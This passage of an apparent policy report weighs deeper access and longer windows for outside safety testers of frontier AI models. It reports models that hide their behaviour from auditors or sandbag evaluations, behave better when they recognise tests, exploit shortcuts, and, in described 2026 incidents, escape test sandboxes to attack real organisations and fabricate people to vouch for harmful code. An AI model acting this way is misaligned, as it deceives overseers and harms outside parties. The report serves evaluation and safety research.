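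Combining the results of many agents raised the success rate from 13% to 42% without any change in access, because a single agent tended to fixate on its first idea. Four agents would have reached 43% if their failures had been unrelated and the combining step had always picked out a correct answer. Anthropic ran "many", so either some of the failures were shared or the combining step lost some correct answers. The result is also less reliable than it looks, because Anthropic used this same audit to develop the agents and to test them. The training-data search counts as information rather than access to the model, so a developer could hand over the weights but withhold the data, leaving the tester without one of the two things that mattered most here.

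Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether such findings hold for more than one model. AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and resists admitting to it. An AI investigator examined each version with ordinary chat and at most one extra tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of version and tool. Because the investigator was always the same, differences in the results come from the tools and not from the user's skill.

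| What the investigator had | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many messages as the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that begins many of the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it slightly on the models with the most effective training against confession. In the hardest group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with plain chat, and the best tool added only 2.1 points.

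One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which highlighted themes of regulation and government, but in 15 when writing the start of the model's replies. Another model praised researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, and no white-box tool helped find this. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour.

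A tester who can only send chat messages couldn't use these three tools, which require writing the start of the model's reply or sending text without the usual markers of who is speaking. A developer could allow this without exposing activations or weights, so it's an easy way to improve on ordinary API access.

The weak results for white-box tools are some evidence against their usefulness, because Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to interpret than real ones. They used narrow fine-tuning, which leaves clear traces in the activations. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it used its tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never tried it. The output of white-box tools is also long and noisy, and a person with a week to study it might learn more from it. None of the twelve tools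 involved fine-tuning, so AuditBench doesn't show what testers could find that way.

If a model doesn't try to conceal its behaviour, auditors may not need much to catch it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models to one person working with an automated auditing agent. The person identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, but not to hide what they did, and cleared the two harmless ones.

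### The sandbagging games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, describes the experiment closest to a real outside evaluation. A red team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, hid some of their ability during tests. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were harmless, but the red team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits to confuse the auditors. For instance, Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched between languages while reasoning.

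A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. They had the weights throughout, but could not train the models in the first phase. They spent up to 160 person-hours in that phase reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked solutions. The referee didn't tell them their results between the phases.

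| Model | Truth | Team's confidence that it was sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the team got only Oak right. They were confident that Cedar was the only model that anyone should deploy. (The figures are probably more extreme than the team's real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to count as catching a sandbagger.)

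Prompting misled the team most. They tried many prompts on each model, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and treated a large improvement as a sign of sandbagging. But harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did. An AI agent that read the transcripts found Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test suspicious, since a score so near half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked much bigger than it was. The team expected a bigger model to do better and thought its ordinary mistakes were deliberate. Outside testers also expect a new model to perform at a certain level, and could make the same error.

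The probes did better than prompting. They gave high scores for Cedar on test after test, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, which the team noticed but could not correct for. The team had no good way to check what the probes were detecting, so it gave them little weight. The probes did not change the team's verdict, although they were the only tool that pointed to the right answer in the first phase.

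In the second phase, the team trained models on a single worked solution from a test and then measured them on the rest of that test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the jump on each test matched how much ability it had been hiding. This reversed the team's view. Maple improved so little that the team stopped suspecting it.

Fine-tuning misled the team about Oak, which hid its ability only on hacking exercises that required tools. The team ran out of time to set up training for those exercises. They trained Oak on other kinds of task, saw no improvement in its hacking, and became less confident in their correct suspicion that it was hiding ability. Taylor and colleagues later found that one worked hacking solution would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The team also ran out of time before training Yew. They classified two of the five models correctly.

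They also tried training the models to stop refusing requests, but this revealed no hidden ability. This matters in practice because a helpful-only version is often the most that outsiders receive. Earlier researchers had some success with this kind of training, but their training examples were usually much more similar to the tests.

Even with unlimited time, there would still have been false alarms, because harmless models sometimes improved after one example too. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, and so did the small trusted model that the team used for comparison on one of its tests. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A single example from the right test brought out everything Cedar and Oak were hiding, but the improvement doesn't show whether a model was holding back or just needed help.

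This is less of a problem for someone testing for dangerous abilities than it was for the blue team. If one worked example makes a model ten points better at a task, the model was ten points more capable than it appeared in the first test, whatever the reason. Baobab's improvement was a false sign of sandbagging, but it may have been real evidence of greater ability. It is also one of the few results here that resemble the case of M, whose ability nobody had deliberately hidden.

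### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research bases its case for white-box access on a different problem: models behave better when they recognise a test. The figures for Mythos Preview suggested that a model's chain of thought can leave out most of its suspicions that it is being tested. Using a newer tool that turns activations into sentences, Anthropic found signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though the model had never written it down.

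To learn how the model would behave without the suspicion, a tester has to suppress it and rerun the test. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by damping the relevant activations, and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo therefore wants developers to give outside testers a version of the model that allows the same suppression, as well as access to activations. It also wants outside testers to have whatever access the developer's own staff had, unless the developer can show that it isn't needed.

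Apollo's argument depends on a strong premise, that testers must assume models always recognise tests and that this always affects the results. The measurements support the weaker claim that models recognise tests a minority of the time and that this noticeably changes some behaviours. Apollo also earns its income from this kind of testing, and most of its white-box evidence comes from developers' work on their own models, which outsiders haven't been able to check.

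The other experiments give further reasons for caution. Probes in the sandbagging games responded to double negatives, so a signal that looks like a model suspecting a test may be something else. In AuditBench, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. Suppressing a model's suspicion could likewise produce behaviour that would never occur in normal use. Apollo also claims that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs. Taylor and colleagues cite work showing that training can disguise activations, and they forbade their red team to try this.

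Reading a model's internals looks most useful when the model recognises that it is being tested, because prompting through an API can't substitute for it. How often a model recognises a test depends on the test, so one tester with access to activations can't correct everyone else's results. Each tester would need to measure recognition on their own tests. If they all used the developer's tool for suppressing recognition, a fault in it could make them all miss the same problems.

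### Is one well-equipped tester enough?

For abilities that prompts don't bring out, the evidence favours fine-tuning clearly. It recovered most of the missing knowledge in the tampering experiments, and one example from the right test was enough for both sandbaggers. The blue team were the same people in both phases of the game, so better staff can't explain why they changed their minds about Cedar, and extra hours alone probably can't either. For hidden goals and habits, reading the internals added little to good black-box tools, except in Anthropic's replay of one audit. A developer that will grant only one kind of deeper access would therefore probably reduce the shared miss more with fine-tuning than with activations, at least for dangerous abilities. (It would also have to weigh the risk of leaks.)

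The evidence for these conclusions is limited. Researchers had deliberately put almost all of the hidden behaviours and abilities into the models they tested, and Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden this way may be easier to bring out than those of a model with its own reasons for hiding them. The hidden-objective and saboteur audits used Anthropic's own models. The other studies used open models, from 1.5 billion weights up to the size of Llama 3.3 70B or somewhat larger, which were well behind the strongest closed models. Interpretability may be the hardest method to apply to larger models. The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long.

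The earlier example assumed that one tester with deeper access finds 60% of the dangers that API testers all miss. That reduced the chance that four testers all miss a danger from 30% to 12%. The blue team, with fine-tuning and a deadline, caught one of two sandbaggers, so 60% isn't absurd, though two models are too few to confirm it. Suppose someone else who can fine-tune replaces a second API tester. If the two testers with deeper access miss the same things, the figure stays at 12%. If their misses are unrelated, it falls to about 5%, which adds 1.32 bits, as much as the first replacement did.

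The blue team's failures suggest that the second case is closer to the truth, at least at first. The team missed Oak because it hadn't yet built the right training set-up, and kept suspecting Yew because it hadn't trained Yew at all. Another team would have made different choices about what to do first. Testers with fine-tuning access also have to guess which task to train on, and their guesses can differ. Only a tester with the same access can check whether an improvement after fine-tuning is real or the model has just memorised something, as it did at tic-tac-toe.

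Even testers who can fine-tune a model would miss some dangers. Fine-tuning needs worked solutions, and for open-ended work such as research there may be none to train on. Testers could instead reward the model for good results, but a model could underperform so consistently that it never produces a success to reward. A model might also do well on tasks that resemble the testers' training and keep holding back on others. Adding more testers who can fine-tune would do little about these cases. Reading the model's internals is one of the few methods that might help.

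## What does deeper access cost developers in security?

Letting an outsider fine-tune a model or read its activations makes it more likely that someone will find an ability like M's. It also brings people the developer doesn't employ closer to the weights and to information that a thief or competitor would value. Developers worry most about theft, but in the summer of 2026 some outside tests stopped because models had broken into real organisations' systems while testers were measuring their hacking ability.

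### The Access–Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, maps the security risks of third-party access. It draws on three online workshops and individual consultations with experts. The 39 participants included staff from AI developers and from organisations that test models. Google, which has closed models that outsiders test, supported the project.

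Their Access–Risk Matrix rates eight kinds of access against seven kinds of risk, with an extra column for weaponisation, the harm someone might go on to do with the model. A rating is high if the access is a main route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps noticeably, and low if it contributes little or only indirectly. The table shows the ratings for the four kinds of access that matter most here, with a dash where there is no rating. It leaves out system settings, training data, the tools and connections around the model, and the hardware the model runs on.

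| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing the model | Seeing evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – | Medium |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model for its later users | – | – | High | Low |
| Jailbreak: someone gets past the safety training or filters | High | Medium | High | Medium |
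| Accidental exposure: sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise: someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: a tester's access stays open after the work ends | Medium | – | High | – |
| Weaponisation: someone uses the model to do harm | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Hurel and colleagues consider changing the model the riskiest kind of access overall, and they consider sending queries and seeing evaluation results the least risky. They argue that every kind of access carries some risk, which rises by degrees, so they reject a simple split between safe black-box and dangerous white-box access. Even plain queries can be used for distillation, which means training a new model on huge numbers of another model's answers. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this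 with OpenAI's models.

Low-risk access can also lead to more serious breaches. A developer's list of the dangers it worries about can't hurt anyone directly, but an intruder who found it on a tester's server would learn where the developer thinks its model is weak. An intruder might also use a stolen login with few rights to get one with more.

A developer can't use the ratings alone to decide whether to grant a particular request, because they measure how much a kind of access contributes to an attack, not how likely anyone is to try one. The ratings also group together very different arrangements. "Reading internals" ranges from receiving a few activations from a server to having a full copy of the weights, and only the full copy seems to justify the high rating for theft. "Changing the model" covers both training a private copy and editing the version the public uses, but only someone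 who can edit the public version can plant a backdoor in it.

This probably explains why Charnock and colleagues rank the same things differently. They count fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access and consider white-box access the greatest security risk. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, expect others to revise them, and say that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

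### What each kind of access exposes

A tester who reads activations through an API never holds the weights but can still learn something about how the developer built the model. Even log-probabilities can reveal the size of a model's layers. With activations and gradients, a tester might be able to recover some of the model's parameters, according to Charnock and colleagues. For the developer this is mostly a commercial loss, since a competitor learning a network's width hardly makes the public less safe.

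Fine-tuning creates a new model that is often more dangerous, since testers do it to bring out capabilities the original didn't show. M, for example, could take over a pump controller only after someone had trained it on solved exercises. The retrained copy is worth stealing, and so are the exercises, which a thief could use to bring out the same ability in any similar model they obtained. Testers' notes on which training worked are nearly as sensitive.

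The matrix has no separate row for helpful-only models, because testers reach them by sending ordinary queries. The high rating for jailbreaks doesn't quite fit these models, since a model that never refuses needs no jailbreak. The greater danger is a stolen login or, in extreme cases, a dishonest tester. In August 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to take large volumes of data. A thief who stole a biology tester's access tokens could ask a helpful-only model any question without needing its weights.

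Longer access gives thieves more time, and testers accumulate more transcripts that could leak. But much of the danger comes from access that nobody remembers to switch off. A 20-day test whose accounts close on the last day is probably safer than a five-day test whose accounts stay open for a year.

Each additional team increases all these risks. Every team brings its own staff, laptops and accounts, and Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If each team with deeper access had, hypothetically, an independent 1% chance of causing a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two teams and 3.9% with four.

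Each added team brings less benefit than the one before, while the leak risk grows at a nearly steady rate. In the earlier example, one team with deeper access cut the chance that everyone misses a danger from 30% to 12%, and a second cut it to about 5% if the two missed unrelated things. On the same assumptions, a third would cut it to about 2% and a fourth to just under 1%. The fourth team adds almost as much leak risk as the first but lowers the chance of a missed danger by about one percentage point, compared with eighteen for the first. The right number of teams depends on how bad a leak is compared with a missed danger, but a second team is much easier to justify than a fifth.

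### Why a leak of the weights is different

In February 2023 Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a network whose users share files with one another. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta's approval process could do little to prevent it, because every recipient had a complete copy and one leaked copy was enough to make the model public.

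Of the cases Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate their risk categories, this is the only one in which outsiders had received the model itself. It is an argument against sending weights to many people, but it provides little evidence about testers who work through an API.

Developers' case for refusing access rests on the fact that they can't recall weights once strangers have copied them, whereas they can replace a stolen password, close an account or improve a filter. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters, on hardware the developer can't see, and can train it further. The maker of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals launched in 2023, claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available model, on data about malware.

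A leak of the weights would also change which test results matter, since anyone with a copy could bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. A developer could fairly object that giving testers the weights to measure what a thief could do with them makes theft more likely.

Few testers need their own copy of a model's weights. A developer's servers can carry out fine-tuning, dampen an activation or apply a probe at a tester's request and return only the result. These operations cover almost all the methods that have uncovered hidden abilities and objectives in experiments so far. Testers who invent their own methods need more freedom than a fixed set of functions allows, but they can work on the developer's premises.

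The hardest case is probably a government tester with classified questions, which it can't enter into a company's computers. The developer may have to send the model to the tester, or both sides may have to trust neutral hardware.

### What the controls prevent and cost

Hurel and colleagues list controls for every risk in the table above except model manipulation. They assign all the technical controls to developers, while testers share responsibility for most of the procedural controls and all the contractual ones. A developer that grants deeper access therefore takes on most of the engineering, which may help explain developers' reluctance to grant it.

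When testers get access to a model's internals through an API, they send requests, the developer's servers do the calculations, and the weights stay on those servers. Testers have no copy of the weights to lose, though some information about the design can still leak through the answers. The developer has to build and maintain the interface, and testers can only do what it allows. If all testers rely on the same interface, a fault in it could mislead them all.

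A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and only what both sides have agreed on, such as a score, comes out. The tester can't copy the model, and the developer can't see the questions, so it can't train its next model on them.

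Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to run before developers can rely on them at scale. At the time of their paper, enclaves still needed all parties online at once. A tester who receives only a score also can't see the transcripts, where a broken tool or a marking error would show up.

Testers can work at the developer's offices, using its computers and reading sensitive documents in a supervised room. Other industries routinely do this with auditors. It would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, because testers don't take home a copy of the model. But the developer can see the private questions and tools that testers bring, and a small organisation may not be able to send people away for weeks.

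Under least privilege, each tester gets only the access the agreed task requires, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. But someone has to decide in advance what the task requires, and a discovery may call for more access than planned. CAISI needed further analysis to see that the two flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were dangerous. A tester with narrow permissions would have to stop and ask for more access before doing that kind of analysis.

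Expiring accounts keep outside evaluators from retaining access indefinitely, and their one significant drawback is that they make replication harder. An outsider who wants to repeat a test a year later needs the same model, but both the account and the model may be gone.

Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening for testers' staff and a mandatory check of each organisation's security before it gets access. These checks should catch some dishonest insiders and many careless ones, but they also favour large or long-established testers. If only the same few organisations pass every developer's check, the testers will become more alike, which the five proposals are meant to prevent.

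In February 2026 METR described how it protects information that developers share with it. It sorts this information into six levels of confidentiality. METR gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating that model can send it prompts or read its answers.

New METR staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR's list of easy ways to leak information by accident includes showing meeting titles on screens outside conference rooms and telling someone that METR does *not* have access to a model. Staff can log in only with phishing-resistant authentication, and for most services they must use a device METR has approved. They keep a log of slips and near-misses.

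This is a serious regime for a nonprofit, and it addresses the risks that the matrix attaches to ordinary queries: stolen logins and careless talk. But the description is METR's own. The certificate METR mentions, SOC 2 Type I, covers whether an organisation's controls were well designed at a given date, but not whether they worked over the following months. The controls protect transcripts, timetables and API access, so they are weak evidence of how well a tester would protect model weights. Keeping each evaluation secret within the organisation also means that fewer colleagues can check the work. None of METR's measures deals with a model that does something harmful during a test.

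### When models under test reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was not an outside test, but it led Anthropic to search 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model, working in or with a test environment run by the security company Irregular, broke into a real organisation's systems.

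In the exercises, the models had to find a piece of hidden information in a simulated network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but there was, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers.

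Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers had checked the fictional name but missed a little-known real site. The tests typically had to be finished within 48 to 72 hours, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in. The same scenario affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also attacked a real website with the fictional target's name, and ComplexDiscovery, a news site, traced a disclosure by Meta to Irregular's environments, bringing the number of developers affected by Irregular's mistake to three.

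In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the internet access was deliberate, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains. The institute wanted its agents to work under the conditions a human attacker would have, and the developers' filters against hacking were off for the same reason. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped everything within about an hour. They found no evidence of real harm.

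All these testers had black-box access, with no weights and no fine-tuning. The models reached outside systems through queries and the surrounding tools, and Hurel and colleagues had rated queries among the least risky kinds of access. They had focused on human attackers and human error and mostly set aside the model's own misbehaviour, so none of their seven categories describes these incidents.

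The incidents had overlapping causes. An internet connection was open, by mistake or by choice, and the instructions didn't make clear what was off limits. Some of UK AISI's prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible without going beyond its scope. Monitoring caught problems only afterward, if at all. Anthropic first described its incidents mainly as an operational failure, but Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of that account. It now thinks its models were willing to risk harm to finish a task and explained away good evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated repeat of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

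That assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Nobody had noticed it for seven months.

### The pauses and the new safeguards

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its search. By 31 August it had let outside testers start again, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Irregular paused the evaluations involved. UK AISI stopped the related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI promised to review how it handles outside testing, including who decides on internet access and lowered safeguards.

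Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to accept a set of conditions:

- The exercise runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers check the seal before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, testers have the model look for holes in the environment under close human supervision, and confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.
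- Every prompt spells out what is off limits, as an instruction.
- A monitor follows each run live and ends it if the model goes out of bounds.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the test's scope. UK AISI is adopting similar measures, with finer control over which parts of the network an agent can reach.

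These measures would probably have stopped most of what happened, but each has weaknesses. Live monitoring of hacking tests is hard because the permitted behaviour already looks like an attack, and Irregular says existing tools flag most of it. When Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents, the live ones caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept describing the environment as a simulation.

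Outsiders can't easily check the repairs either. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted an expert named Woodward on Irregular's account: "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader."

Sealing the environment also makes tests somewhat less accurate. Irregular argues that an exercise without the internet is a poor imitation of an attack, because real attackers use it. Sealed tests may therefore underrate a model that is good at using what it finds online. Careful instructions about what is off limits may also make an exercise easier to recognise as a test, and some models behave better when they recognise one. Both safeguards can prevent real accidents, but testers may all miss the same problems if they all adopt them.

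### Do the controls make the risk acceptable?

Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can likely manage the risks of deeper access with technical means and practices from other industries, and that the benefits might outweigh the remaining risks. RUSI recommends that security concerns not delay safety-critical evaluation. Both positions rest mostly on expert judgement and comparison with other industries. Comparing evaluators with bank auditors works well for access to documents and logins, since auditors also read secrets and mostly keep them. It works less well for access to the model being tested, because a model, unlike a bank's ledgers, can try to break into other companies during the test.

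Hurel and colleagues give no case of an outside safety tester losing a closed model's weights, which is reassuring, but hardly any tester has had the chance. Even 20 tests with deeper access and no leak would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a leak rate of nearly one in seven. The true rate is surely far lower, but the lack of incidents can't show that.

The risk of theft depends on where the weights are kept. If a vetted team fine-tunes the model on the developer's own servers, using accounts that expire, the developer risks leaking a few design details and losing some sensitive training exercises. That risk seems acceptable for a model strong enough to need the test. This arrangement also fits the evidence, because fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities better than reading activations did. Sending testers copies of the weights doesn't seem acceptable, because no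 contract can bring the copies back and most testers would gain little from having them.

In April 2026, Anthropic began cutting the number of internal human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. Letting outside testers fine-tune a model through an API is compatible with this change, since they don't need such accounts.

The risk of harm by the model itself is less settled. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without filters but kept their safety training. In one incident the model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, though in reruns it usually carried on. A helpful-only version has less of that training, and a version a tester has fine-tuned to hack may have less still. The proposal that does most to reduce the shared miss therefore also removes one of the last layers of protection when the tester connects the model to tools.

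A developer could allow the fine-tuning but require that the resulting model run only in an environment that both its own engineers and the tester's have tried to break. This takes time and at best doubles the chance of spotting a misconfiguration. A developer's own sandbox can also fail, as the escape at OpenAI in July showed.

Any judgement that the risk is acceptable will also go out of date. UK AISI weighed and accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, but says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

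## What do longer testing windows buy and delay?

Giving testers more time adds little to a developer's security risk, as long as their accounts close when the work ends. The main drawback is delay. Outside testing usually happens in the last weeks before a launch, when the model is nearly finished and the company wants to sell it, so an extra day of testing may push the release back by a day.

### How long testers have had

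The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a norm for the length of testing windows. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to give testers time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This is not a fixed minimum, because the right length depends on the danger, the method and how new the method is.

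All but the last row of this table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen's list of testing times that developers and testers have disclosed. A language model did most of the searching and miclchen spot-checked the results, so an entry or two may be wrong. The last column converts each time into weekdays.

| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed time | Business days, roughly |
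|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
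| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | A week, with 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 |

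Most of these windows are about a quarter of the Code's figure. GPT-5's came closest, since METR got access four weeks (20 weekdays) before the release, but its evaluation took three of those weeks. UK AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Anthropic called this "fairly short notice".

The Mythos 5.1 entry comes from IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which describes this as the first time Anthropic had left out UK AISI. A British government spokesperson told IT Pro that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but did not say for how long.

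Many developers disclose no testing times, so the table may not be typical. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days. In the survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose "more than three weeks" as its longest window. But it wrote that it intended to share its model with testers, so that window may only have been planned. xAI had commissioned no outside tests of the model in question.

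Some testing periods have been longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before release, and its red teamers for GPT-4o had access to versions of the model about ten weeks before launch. OpenAI didn't state how long any one tester worked.

### What the extra days are for

A tester can run existing tests in three working days, but building a new one takes longer. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model came out on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Withholding one was probably more useful than giving a hurried all-clear, which readers might have taken for a thorough one.

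Longer windows also give testers more time to repair faulty tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists missing files, unreliable tools, wrong answer keys and refusals among the faults that make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a hacking exercise takes a model 24 hours, and the tester then needs a day to read the transcripts and fix whatever went wrong. Five business days allow two such rounds, and 20 allow ten. With more computers, the tester could run fifty copies of the exercise at once, but a broken tool would affect all of them.

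Reading transcripts can lower an estimate as well as raise it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. It lowered the figure to about six hours after its staff found successes in which the model had exploited shortcuts instead of doing the work. A tester who had to report before reading the transcripts would have given a figure roughly twice as high.

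More runs also make a result more precise. In May 2026 UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two practice networks that the model had to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the model got through one network in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. Twelve successes in forty attempts would narrow the range to about 18% to 45%.

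A tester can do much of this repetition at once if the developer allows enough queries. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers of its o3 model had higher limits than the public, and that these limits could depend on what was technically feasible.

Results also depend on how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI notes that when UK AISI raised the limit on its practice networks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. The company recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. Some of UK AISI's published comparisons use a limit of only 2.5 million tokens, which makes models easy to compare but, according to the institute, understates what they can do.

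Fine-tuning may be the method that needs the most time. Training M took a few hours, but someone first had to write two hundred solved exercises for a toy controller. The blue team in the sandbagging games failed to catch Oak because it ran out of time to set up training for hacking tasks. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues argue that information is less useful to testers who have no time to read it.

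This evidence is indirect. The token results show the effect of using more tokens, which a tester with enough computers could do in a week. Nobody seems to have given two teams the same model, one for a week and the other for four, and compared their reports. The closest case is the blue team's failure to detect a sandbagging model, which involved only one team and one model.

### Twenty business days on a crowded calendar

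Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 14 American business days later, excluding Labor Day. A testing window of 20 business days for Opus 5.5 would have had to open on 24 August, while the window for Fable 5.1 was still open.

The overlap needn't delay anything if a version of Opus 5.5 worth testing existed by 24 August. If it didn't exist until 15 September, a one-week test would still have fitted before the launch, but a 20-day test would have moved the release to about 13 October, a three-week delay as long as the gap between the two models.

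Releases were no less frequent over the summer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. Including the two September releases, only one of the five gaps between consecutive releases was longer than 20 weekdays, and the shortest was eight.

Some releases don't need a full window. The Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models applies when a new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks than one already assessed, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 might qualify, since Anthropic says neither went beyond its most capable models. Models that set new records generally wouldn't qualify, and they need the testing time most.

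Testers may have to evaluate several models in the same period. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the day Opus 5.5 came out, and had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Testing those four models and Fable 5.1 for 20 business days each would take one team 100 business days, or require five teams. Charnock and colleagues assume that testers have the same number of staff however long the window is, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A longer window may not add hours if the same six people are testing three models at once.

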